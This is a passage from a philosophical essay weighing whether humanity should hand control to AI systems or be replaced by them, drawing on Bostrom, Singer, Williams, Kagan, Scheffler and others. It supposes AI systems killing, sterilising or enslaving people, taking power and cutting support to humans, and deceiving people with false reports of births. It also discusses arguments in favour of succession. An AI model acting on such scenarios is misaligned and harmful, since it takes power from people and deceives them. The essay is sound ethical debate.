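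The model also assumes that success helps everybody, which several people questioned in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If only a tenth of people get the 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40, the average lifespan after a successful launch is 176 years. The threshold is therefore still 77%, but nine in ten people would be risking their lives for a launch that gives them no extra years even if it succeeds.

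Another objection in the discussion was that an AI, or the people who control it, might do something worse than kill everyone. Even a fairly small chance of lasting misery can reverse the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance of success, an 82% chance of quick death and an 8% chance of 1,400 years in a servitude as bad as ordinary life is good. Success adds 140 years to the average and servitude subtracts 112, leaving 28, which is less than the 40 years that people already have.

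People might also get longer lives some other way. If ordinary medical research were going to give them 700 years, the threshold would fall to 50%. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but notes that such progress has been slow.

The model's most important gap for the question of an AI-dominated future is that it covers launching superintelligence but not letting it rule. An AI doesn't need to run the courts or the army to find a cure for Alzheimer's. If people could get the cures and stay in charge, the 1,400 years would be no argument for a handover unless AI systems could deliver much more, or much sooner, when they were in control.

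### Do people want what the model counts?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want things that life-years don't measure. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more complex view, so its implications are worth working out. He also thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people love both their parents, who would gain from speed, and their children, who would gain from delay.

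That works only for relatives who are already alive. A woman of 30 may care a lot about grandchildren who won't be born for decades. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes this point in *Full speed ahead!*, saying that he cares about future generations, which Bostrom's analysis excludes. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is probably right about their answers, but people who have never taken a cure for ageing seriously might change their minds if the prospect became real.

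Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's model for a 20% risk of killing everyone that falls by a tenth each year. People who care only about themselves should wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they would give up 10% of that for the sake of later generations, they should wait 11 years, which cuts the risk from about 19% to about 6% and still leaves them a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

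Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected more fundamentally, comparing the paper's viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't mind killing other people to stay alive. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality. The comparison is unfair to person-affecting views, which give every living person's life equal weight. But he has a point about the surgery analogy, because a failed launch would also kill the family that a patient who dies in surgery leaves behind.

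The people who decide might also be less concerned about others than the model assumes. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even bigger gambles. For example, an elderly billionaire who owns an AI company and has a rare cancer would have a strong motive to launch early. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, which raises the separate question of who has the right to impose such a risk.

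### Complaints about death and extinction

Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest model thus treats a 90% chance that everyone dies the same as a lottery that is certain to kill nine in ten people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would call the lottery mass murder. When a commenter made a similar comparison, Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. He is right, but those reasons concern what people can demand of each other, which a sum of life-years does not take into account.

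Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, starts with such demands. It holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. In 2017, Finneron-Burns used the theory to examine four reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

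1. Millions of possible people would never exist.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would die or be in pain.
4. People would suffer psychological trauma.

She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because nobody suffers from never having been born and the loss of civilisation isn't a complaint that belongs to any particular person. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If so, the generations who were never born could have a complaint. But so, presumably, could the digital minds that people might have created instead, so the reply would give little support to keeping the future human.

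On Finneron-Burns's account, how humanity ends matters a great deal. If AI systems killed everyone, each victim would have about as strong a complaint as anyone can have. A court can award money to the family when one person dies, but nobody would be left to receive compensation after an extinction.

A launch that only *might* kill everyone is harder to judge. If it increases each person's life expectancy, perhaps nobody can reasonably reject it, and the chance of a much longer life is a kind of compensation for the risk. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them. But even if complaints are judged by prospects, the 20-year-old can object that a later launch would be much safer for her.

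The 90-year-old can object to waiting, though. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch is 50% now and would be 17% in ten years. If he would die during the wait, an immediate launch gives him a 50% chance of a long life and waiting gives him none. For the woman who would live through the wait, waiting improves the chance of surviving the launch by only 33 percentage points, so his complaint looks at least as strong as hers. Contractualism compares complaints one person at a time, so it wouldn't matter if most people were in her position. It could therefore favour an even earlier launch than Bostrom's calculations do. The best reply on her behalf is that a failed launch would kill her, while waiting would only fail to save him, and people usually have a stronger complaint against being killed than against not being rescued.

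Suppose instead that AI systems sterilise everybody but otherwise treat them well. People who wanted children would lose one of the most important things in their lives, and even those who didn't would lose control over their own bodies. Some would despair at belonging to the last generation. These complaints come from living people, so a contractualist can count them. Compensation would not necessarily answer them. Sweden and several American states have paid victims of forced sterilisation, but few people think the payments made the sterilisations acceptable. An AI could offer far more than money, perhaps centuries of healthy life, and some people might accept sterilisation in exchange, but the offer would answer the complaints only of those who were free to refuse it.

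If humanity dies out because people choose to have fewer children, as in Shiller's proposal, the complaints are much weaker. Nobody dies early or loses a choice. The last few humans might be lonely and have nobody to nurse them, but machines could make up for much of this by providing care and perhaps company. Someone who longs for humanity to continue might still be heartbroken, but preventing extinction would require other people to have children they didn't want, and they could more reasonably reject that. If the choice is free, anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong probably needs to argue that humanity's survival matters in itself, beyond what it means to the people who are alive.

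### Compensation for lost work and lost power

Most people who lose out in a transition may lose their jobs rather than their lives. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose AI costs 100 translators $30,000 a year each and saves everyone else $10 million a year. The winners could pay the translators the full $3 million and keep $7 million. If they don't, each translator is still $30,000 a year worse off and has the same complaint as before, even though the winners could have compensated them.

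Fully compensating a translator who loses her job to AI would replace her income, but not the usefulness of her skill or the colleagues she saw every day. Some of that is replaceable, since retired people often find other things to do and are glad to have the time. But someone who has spent 20 years getting good at something may not want to replace it with a hobby.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that everyone alive during the transition should get a share of the benefits, partly as compensation for the risk they were exposed to. This seems right, and it would cover many people whom a scheme for displaced workers would miss, such as a farmer who never loses work to AI but whose life was still put at risk. But the share can compensate people only if the transition succeeds, and they may never have agreed to run the risk.

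Finally, suppose nobody dies and everyone lives comfortably while AI systems make all the important decisions. Each person's complaint might seem small, because most people have almost no influence over civilisation today. Someone who loses a vote that never decided an election but gains good health and plenty of money may feel well compensated. Contractualists don't add up small complaints, so they can't multiply this one by eight billion.

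But a vote also gives people some protection, because together they can remove a government that treats them badly. If AI systems later cut the payments or closed the hospitals, people without power could do nothing about it. The complaint is therefore partly about security, which makes it much more serious, and offering more comfort doesn't answer it, because people could lose that comfort too. Someone who sells her house in return for a pension can go to court if the payments stop, but people who had also handed over the courts would have to rely on the AI systems' goodwill. To make their compensation secure, they would need to keep enough power to enforce it.

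## Is favouring humans a prejudice?

People who want to keep enough power to protect themselves from AI are putting their own species first, and Larry Page reportedly called that a prejudice. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes hearing Page and Elon Musk argue about AI at Musk's party in the Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", which in Tegmark's account meant treating life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

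Accounts of the insult disagree about its date. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* summarises a New York Times report that also puts it in 2015. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Perhaps they had the argument more than once. Musk has often told the story. In the version Fortune (2023) published, he answered, "Well, what team are you on Larry?" In April 2026 he told a court that OpenAI existed because of the insult, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

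None of these accounts comes from Page. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and Tegmark had co-founded an institute whose research programme Musk had pledged to fund. But Tegmark clearly liked Page and describes his position sympathetically, so there is little reason to doubt that Page said something like this.

Even so, the charge of prejudice doesn't fit Musk's question. He wanted to know what digital minds would do, and someone with no preference for carbon-based life could have asked the same thing.

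### Species, race and silicon

The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal amounts of suffering matter equally, unless there is some relevant difference between the sufferers.
3. Race is not a relevant difference, because it has no bearing on how much a burn hurts.
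4. Species has no bearing on that either.
5. So discounting a being's suffering because of its species is a prejudice, as discounting it because of race would be.

Singer wants equal consideration, which can mean different treatment, since a pig, for example, has no use for a vote. He also thinks it is usually worse to kill a being that is aware of itself and has plans for the future, but he wants people to judge whether a being is like this by looking at the individual.

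The argument also works with "material" in place of "species". If a machine can suffer, being made of silicon doesn't make its suffering matter less. The argument doesn't depend on whether any machine can suffer, which is a separate dispute. Musk seems to accept this reasoning. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026, "Cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok." So he can side with humanity without holding that pain matters less when a non-human feels it.

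Page's conclusion needs much more than this, because a mind can deserve kindness without deserving control, as Christiano's example of an automated PepsiCo showed. Singer's argument also protects humans. An AI that discounted human suffering because humans are made of carbon would be as prejudiced as a person who discounts animal suffering because animals aren't human.

### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

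In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), Bernard Williams argues that putting humans first need only express the fact that humans are more important *to us*, which is hardly surprising. He thought that critics of speciesism wrongly took it to express a belief that humans are more important, full stop.

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters or fails to matter. In his view, people who look at the stars and conclude that human life is insignificant are as confused as people who thought God had put them at the centre of everything, because they think humans fall short of a standard that doesn't exist. If he is right, Sutton's four stages of the universe can't show that humans ought to make way for designed beings.

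Singer can reply that he doesn't need one either, since pain is bad for whoever feels it. Williams then asks why sentience or self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. We value self-awareness, and we couldn't have any values without it, but we also value human beings as such. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how rational the person is.

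The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care, and that membership of a species gives us no such reason. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), a defence of Williams, points out that if reasons like that exist, there could also be one for humans to care about humanity. This seems logically right, but it gives neither side an advantage, because each relies on something it takes to be basic and can't prove to the other.

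Racists might say that race is basic for them too. Williams thinks the cases differ because racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who say "it's a human being" don't usually look for a further reason. He admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced, and that a critic could take it as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. Savulescu objects that people who simply cared about race, and offered no excuses for it, would still be racists. The absence of bad excuses therefore can't be what makes favouring humans acceptable.

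Another of Williams's contrasts works less well for AI than for animals. He says the only question we face about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how whites should treat them would already be prejudiced. But AI systems can argue, and if one were conscious and asked people to justify their rules, anyone who replied that this was purely a matter for humans would sound a lot like that man.

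Williams also attacks a device that many utilitarians use, an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks taking on all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet if they could. Singer replies that the observer would feel all the pleasures too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose annihilation. Grau doubts that the pleasures would much console anyone who felt all that pain. He may be right, but an observer who found the pain unbearable could still know that the world was worth preserving. Singer could also drop the observer and keep the claim that equal pains count equally.

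### "Which side are you on?"

Williams ends with a story about aliens. They are kind, reasonable and not bad-looking, and they are far more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence is destabilising, so they plan to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

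The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks everyone already has this idea and uses it constantly. People have never had to state it because no other species on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

Williams then supposes that the aliens decide humans are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who has accepted the aliens' impartial principles so far may have no way to refuse, since any reluctance could be another selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?" If the aliens were AI systems, this would be a handover that ended in succession.

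Singer responded to the challenge in 2009. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever see no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no alternative, he thought people should reject the instinct to stand by their tribe, right or wrong, and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks loyalty is all that matters. A German in 1943 who asked only which side he was on would have got the wrong answer. But Singer assumes that people could tell what was right, and in practice they would mostly have to rely on what the aliens told them. A mind much better than ours at arguing could make a massacre sound fair. So even someone who agrees with Singer in principle might sensibly refuse, as a rule, to go along with any clever stranger's argument for removing them.

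One problem with the appeal to loyalty is that Williams never says how much it can justify. He concedes that group loyalties often come with violence and lies about outsiders. Grau claims only that being human is one legitimate consideration among others, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have equal or higher moral status, so his view does not give human interests a veto.

Scott Alexander thinks that people can resist without appealing to loyalty at all. In his 2024 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humans to win. Nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. What matters, Alexander says, is the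 basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't use force. (In 2026 he went on to defend a handover.)

But his aliens are murderers, so we can't tell from the example whether people object to being replaced or only to being murdered. If humans died out by freely choosing to have fewer children, as Shiller proposes, nobody's rights would be violated. Anyone who still objected would need to share Williams's loyalty to humanity or have some other reason to value its survival.

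### Persons, human or not

The philosopher Shelly Kagan disputed Singer's view on the podcast Philosophy Bites (2015). He thinks that most people who look like speciesists are really "personists", who give extra weight to the interests of persons, whatever their species. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), he uses "person" for a being that is rational and aware of itself as existing over time. Most people would think it just as wrong to kill Superman as to kill a human, although Superman comes from Krypton.

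Kagan doubts that this extra weight is mere prejudice. Everyone's moral views rest on intuitions at some point, including Singer's view that beings have a moral claim on us because they can suffer.

Personism would protect both ordinary humans and sufficiently advanced AIs. If an AI could reason, had a sense of its own future and cared what happened in it, it would be wrong for people to delete it to save electricity, or for it to kill people to take their electricity. A simpler system that felt pain but had no sense of its own future would matter morally, as a mouse does, but less than an ordinary human or an advanced AI.

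Newborn babies pose a difficulty for this view because they aren't yet rational or self-aware, and neither are people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Kagan suggests that it also matters whether someone *could have been* a person. A man whose brain damage at birth prevented him from becoming one would then count for more than an animal with the same abilities, but less than a person. Many people will think this still ranks him too low. Human practices also suggest that people value more than abilities. Grau borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse can't reason.

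A bigger worry for humans is that a superintelligence might have higher moral status than they do. It wouldn't if being a person is like being over 18, where everyone past the line has the same status, but it could if moral status keeps rising with ability, as Savulescu believes. Grau quotes him as accepting that smarter people have more of a right to live, and that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

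Robert Nozick argued similarly against meat-eaters that if people may eat animals because animals are less clever, then much cleverer visitors may eat people. Williams noticed that meat-eaters can avoid this conclusion if they care about how much an animal understands, rather than how much less it understands than they do. A human understands what it means to lose the rest of her life, and she understands it just as well when an AI is cleverer than she is.

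Personism gives humans secure protection only if everyone above some threshold of ability counts equally, and it is suspiciously convenient for humans that the threshold should fall just below them. Kagan, who thinks that animals with greater abilities count for more, has to explain why greater abilities don't also make some persons count for more than others. The best explanation is probably that persons can make claims on each other and answer for what they do, and that being ten times as clever doesn't make anyone's claims ten times as strong, though an AI might not be convinced.

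### How far partiality can go

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humans with successors because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She doesn't try to show that humans are more valuable than their possible successors, and she agrees that it would be hard to defend a definition of value that required biological humans. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She expects strangers to agree that everybody may prefer their own family, but not to prefer hers to theirs.

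Panickssery says biology hardwired this preference into her. One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. A racist could also say that he prefers his own kind. Panickssery therefore needs a way to tell acceptable preferences from ugly ones, and the family comparison offers one.

A mother who reads to her daughter every night, but never to the neighbours' children, gives her daughter extra concern. If she steals the neighbours' food to feed her daughter, she denies the neighbours something they have a claim to. Most people think love justifies the reading but not the theft, except perhaps when the daughter is starving. Racism at its worst was much more like the theft, because slaveholders denied enslaved people things they had a claim to, such as their freedom.

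The table applies this test to things people might do for the sake of humans, assuming the AIs are persons in Kagan's sense.

| For the sake of humans, people... | In a family, this is like... | Does it deny anyone's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| never create such AIs | deciding not to have another child | Probably not, since nobody exists to have the claim |
| rescue a human before an AI | saving one's own daughter first | No, if there is time to save only one |
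| give AIs no say in the laws they live under | never consulting an adult lodger about the house rules | Perhaps, especially if the AIs can't leave |
| make AIs work for nothing | adopting a child as a servant | Yes |
| delete AIs to free up electricity | killing the lodger to get the room back | Yes |

By this test, not building the successors is both the easiest and the least objectionable way to keep the future human. This supports Bales's point that the time to object is before such AIs exist. On the total view, not creating happy lives is a loss, but the same objection would apply to a couple who stopped at two children.

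Extra concern has limits even when it doesn't deny anyone's claim. Few people would blame a father who saved his daughter from a fire instead of two strangers. If he let a thousand strangers die to save her, people might understand, but they probably wouldn't think he had done the right thing. The same presumably applies to saving one human instead of a thousand AIs, if the AIs are persons and can't be restored from backups.

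Whether favouritism is acceptable also depends on the job someone is doing. A mother may favour her son, but she is corrupt if she does so as a judge. Governments can favour their citizens over foreigners, within limits, but they shouldn't favour some citizens over others. AIs that people had built, and that lived and worked among them, would be hard to regard as foreigners for long.

If humans may prefer their own kind, AIs may presumably prefer theirs, and an AI that rescued another AI before a human would be no more bigoted than Panickssery is for favouring humans. In an AI-dominated future, even a mild preference like this could mean that humans always come last. People who defend partiality now therefore have a self-interested reason to insist on strict limits to it.

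The boundary of "our own kind" may not follow biology. Savulescu imagines us discovering that half of humanity has always been made of silicon. He thinks hardly anyone would mind, so species can't be what matters. Grau replies that this shows only that the scientific idea of a species doesn't matter, because the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which is the one people feel loyal to. That is a fair defence of Williams, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped that loyalty would exclude all AIs, since an AI that had grown up in a family and shared its jokes and funerals might also come to seem like one of us.

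Panickssery accepts very gradual change, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses it. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps. She rejects a change more like one in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become brilliant and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The forum post *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* raises the hardest question for this position, which is why we should prefer a million years of human growth when it would produce beings as incomprehensible to us as any alien AI.

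She could answer that she values every generation for its own sake, not as a step towards whatever comes last. Most people feel this way about their children. But then her objection is to sudden or unwilling replacement, and some successionists, who think of AIs as humanity's descendants, would be happy for replacement to be slow and voluntary.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* whether fear of AI is a prejudice against strangers. He thinks the fear is reasonable as long as it is about what AIs value and how they would behave, because a human who wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would be just as alarming. But he also points out that if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, each of us has reason to fear other humans with as much power as such an AI, because their values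 differ from ours too. On this argument, humans may not be a single side, and each person may be a side of their own.

Carlsmith would like people to approach AIs with gentleness as well as caution, and to show them some of the tolerance that people with different values already show each other. He knows this can go wrong, and one of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaska's grizzly bears and lived among them for many summers, until one killed and ate him. The strongest objection is that tolerance among humans is usually backed by police and courts, or at least by neighbours who can hit back. Humans can safely be gentle with AIs while humans are stronger, but if AIs became stronger, this gentleness would still restrain humans without restraining the AIs.

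## Does the survival of humanity matter apart from welfare?

Someone can be loyal to humanity without being able to explain what the world would lose if humanity ended. Even without extinction, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too young. According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, extinction seems to differ mainly in that it leaves no survivors. On the total view, that matters because the survivors and their descendants could have been happy, and happy AI systems would do just as well. But there are other reasons to care about human survival, and it is less clear that AI successors could satisfy them.

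### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres separates *going extinct*, the process in which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the situation afterwards. Imagine a catastrophe that kills more and more people. Nearly everyone agrees that each death makes it worse, but they disagree about what happens to its badness when the last person dies:

- It stays where it is, because extinction is bad only for the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.
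- It jumps, because the world has now lost something further. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%.
- It falls, because a world without humans is better than one with them. Most people who think this still oppose killing anyone.

The disagreement matters most if humanity ends gently. If an AI used honest argument to persuade everyone to stop having children, the process might harm hardly anyone. Someone who still objects has to identify a further loss, then explain why the AI doesn't make up for it.

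### Do people's projects need a human future?

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts with how the prospect of human extinction would affect people alive now. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most to be horrified. He thinks few would be indifferent because they would already be dead, or would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the end of all love and friendship against the end of all torture and misery. He also expects many to see less point in what they were doing. Cancer research, for example, could seem less worthwhile because a cure may take decades, and even an immediate cure would help people only for a short time.

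Much of that horror is about loved ones dying young, so Scheffler turns to a case in which nobody has to die young. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no woman has given birth for more than 25 years, and the last generation is growing old. People are so listless that the government opens porn shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler doesn't rely on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do.

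He argues that, in some respects, the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival does. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and people do not treat this as a catastrophe. But if they learned that nobody would be born after them, they would regard that as a catastrophe.

The evidence for this is a novel and some educated guesses. People also grow up knowing that they will die, so they have time to get used to the idea. Scheffler thinks a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would be no better off, because it would lack confidence in its activities from the start. He may be right, but nobody knows. And even if people's projects depend on something, it doesn't follow that it matters more to them than their lives. A pianist wouldn't die to save a piano, though she needs one for nearly everything she cares about.

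Scheffler finds it incredible that the last generation would face the end of humanity calmly if robots looked after them in old age. He is probably right that they would worry about more than their own care, since a cancer researcher, for example, would still have no future patients to help.

Torres could accept all of this and still deny that being extinct is bad, because the last generation's despair is part of going extinct. An AI could relieve that despair by deceiving people, perhaps with convincing reports of babies on another continent. Scheffler imagines people choosing between restoring humanity's future and taking a drug that makes them falsely believe in it, and he thinks they wouldn't regard these as equally good. If so, they want humanity to have a future, and a false belief that it has one doesn't satisfy that desire.

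Whether a future full of AI systems would satisfy these projects probably depends on the project. Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons could take humanity's place. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that their existence would seem as good as human survival.

| Project | Could AI successors give it a point? |
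|---|---|
| Curing cancer | No, because machines don't get cancer |
| Understanding the universe | Yes, and they might finish sooner |
| Writing a symphony | Only if they can appreciate music |
| Keeping a religious festival alive | Only if they celebrate it as their own |
| Helping a nation to flourish | Only if they could belong to the nation |

The last two rows are about belonging, and so is much of Scheffler's doubt. He says that if people we care about live on, the future feels more like a party we left early than a room full of strangers. AI systems that had lived among people and remembered them might also make the future feel less foreign, but a superintelligence that had spent its existence designing chips in a data centre would be a stranger to us.

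Some projects could lose their point even if humanity survived. If AI systems cured cancer next year, a researcher who wanted a cure would be delighted, but one who wanted to help find it would have lost her purpose. So the argument supports keeping people involved in what humanity does, as well as keeping them alive.

Scheffler thinks people need humanity to have a long and healthy future, but it doesn't have to last forever. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, which is funny because the end is billions of years away. The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler's view makes life look like a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next to give its life value, until the last has nobody to rely on. Scheffler can reply that some things, such as relief from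 pain and probably friendship, would still matter to the last generation. But if people need a long future, AI successors that could outlast the sun might be better at providing it than humans.

### Is humanity itself valuable?

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) explores the idea that humanity has final value, which means value for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity into the future. People want tigers to survive, but few want as many tigers as possible. In the same way, someone can want humanity to continue without wanting to maximise the number of happy people.

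This fits well with the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy individual makes the world neither better nor worse. But the intuition has a problem that the philosopher John Broome calls greediness, which Frick discusses. It is easy to see with digital minds. Compare three worlds:

- **Original:** ten people at a well-being of 8 each.
- **Newcomers:** the same ten people at 8, plus 200 digital minds at 5.
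- **Sacrifice:** the same ten people at 7, plus the same 200 digital minds at 6.

Neutrality implies that Newcomers is no worse than Original. Sacrifice is better than Newcomers, because 200 minds gain a unit each and only ten people lose one. If Sacrifice were worse than Original, Newcomers would also have to be worse than Original, which neutrality rules out. So Sacrifice is not worse than Original, even though all ten people are worse off. Adding the minds was supposed to be neutral, but it has offset the harm to those people.

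Being neutral about creating digital minds therefore does surprisingly little to protect humans from them. If humanity has final value, we have a separate reason to ensure its survival, though that reason doesn't help the ten people in Sacrifice, who survive but are worse off.

An AI civilisation might have final value too, but that wouldn't preserve humanity's, just as saving lions wouldn't preserve the value of tigers. Whether AI systems could carry on humanity depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves this open, and that "humanity" seems to refer less to all living humans than to "some corporate entity". An orchestra can replace every player over a century and still be the same orchestra. If humanity is like that, AI systems might gradually join it as humans left. But if the owners sacked all the players and gave its name to a better orchestra, most people would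 say that the old orchestra no longer existed.

Keeping humanity alive would also take few resources. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people, so a superintelligence could keep one small town of humans and use the rest of the galaxy for something else. Anyone who thinks this would be a poor sort of survival must also value something about what humanity does, such as making discoveries or arguing about how to live.

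### Keeping things instead of replacing them

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. On this view, a town might have good reason to keep its medieval church even if it could put up a slightly finer building instead. Cohen argues that people can value something for more than the amount of value in it, both as the particular thing it is and because of its special relation to them. A widow may treasure a scratched wedding ring in both ways, so a better ring would not replace what she values.

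AI successors could hardly satisfy this bias by being better than humans, because it is a bias against replacing valuable things with better ones. They could look after churches and paintings, but they couldn't keep human families or friendships going without humans. The bias gives no reason to object to AI systems that add something valuable without replacing humanity.

Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given and shouldn't shape everything to their own aims. This could count against both designing perfect successors and replacing imperfect humans.

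Other philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who care only about producing the best outcome can explain many of them by treating a thing's history as part of its value. An original Vermeer, for example, may be more valuable than a perfect copy. *Conservatism Reconsidered* similarly argues that Cohen's own cases don't favour his thesis over standard theories of value, though it presents another case that does. If history is just another source of value, humanity's history adds a lot to its value, but something good enough could still outweigh it.

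Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, suggests repairing the bias by basing it on concern for valuable things that can themselves be better or worse off. The revised bias protects a person much better than it protects a church. It may not protect humanity, though, because if everyone lives a long and happy life and has no children, it is hard to say who or what has been harmed. The revised bias would also protect conscious AI systems once they existed.

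### What must a descendant share?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks of AI systems as humanity's descendants, so their taking over looks much more like inheritance than replacement. He points out that people's biological descendants would also change enormously and might have values that disturb people today. Someone from the year 1300 would presumably be appalled by much of what her descendants believe, but few people now wish she could have prevented those beliefs.

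Descendants usually share their ancestors' genes, but people can be just as happy to leave the world to an adopted child. Genetic ties also fade quickly. Ten generations back, or about 300 years, a person has up to 1,024 ancestors, each of whom contributed about 0.1% of that person's DNA on average. Anyone who cares how their family will be doing in 300 years can't be thinking mainly about genes.

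Upbringing is a better candidate. Developers train AI systems on human writing and train them further to behave well, which is a bit like bringing up a child. But parents usually raise a child for her own sake, while a company trains an AI system mostly to do a job.

Hanson is right that descendants needn't share all their ancestors' values. A daughter who converts to another religion is still her parents' daughter. But if she is planning to poison them, they can reasonably disinherit her. Shared values also aren't enough to make someone a descendant, since a stranger who agrees with a couple is not their child.

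Memory matters too. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes weighting everyone's well-being by how connected they are to oneself, and measures connection by shared information. In the simplest version, a person's identity is a collection of separate pieces of information, and everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it. Suppose 90% of a woman's identity is common knowledge that a billion others carry, and 10% is private memories that she shares only with an AI system she has worked with for 20 years. The AI gets half the credit for the memories, so its connection to her is about 5%, while a stranger's is practically zero because credit for the common knowledge is split among a billion people.

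Hendrycks argues that this rules out replacing humanity with trillions of barely happy AI systems, because newcomers who know only what everybody knows just split the credit more thinly. He is right about that case, but the formula depends on average well-being, because the carriers of a piece always share the same total credit. Suppose that only ten people know a song, and each has a well-being of 8. If an AI with a well-being of 1,000 learns the song and the ten people die, the average among those who know it rises from 8 to 1,000. The formula could therefore favour replacing humanity with a few ecstatic AI systems that had learned everything humans knew. Hendrycks doesn't claim that this measure of connection is final.

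Affection may matter more than any of this. Parents are glad to leave the world to their children partly because they love them and hope the children will remember them fondly. People may come to love AI systems too, and perhaps some AI systems will love them back, though it may be hard to tell whether the AI systems' love is real.

Even if AI systems are descendants, that doesn't show they should inherit everything. Children usually inherit when their parents die, and they share the inheritance with their siblings. People with both human and artificial descendants would need a further reason to leave everything to the artificial ones.

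### Who counts as "us"?

Some people hope to avoid the problem by becoming the successors themselves. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes this from building AI systems from scratch that displace humans "like an invasive species". If people enhance and digitise themselves, their lineage continues in a radically different form. Torres thinks biological humans would die out either way, because posthumans would find them useless and in the way. This seems hasty, since people who became posthuman might have parents and friends who hadn't, and might not see them that way.

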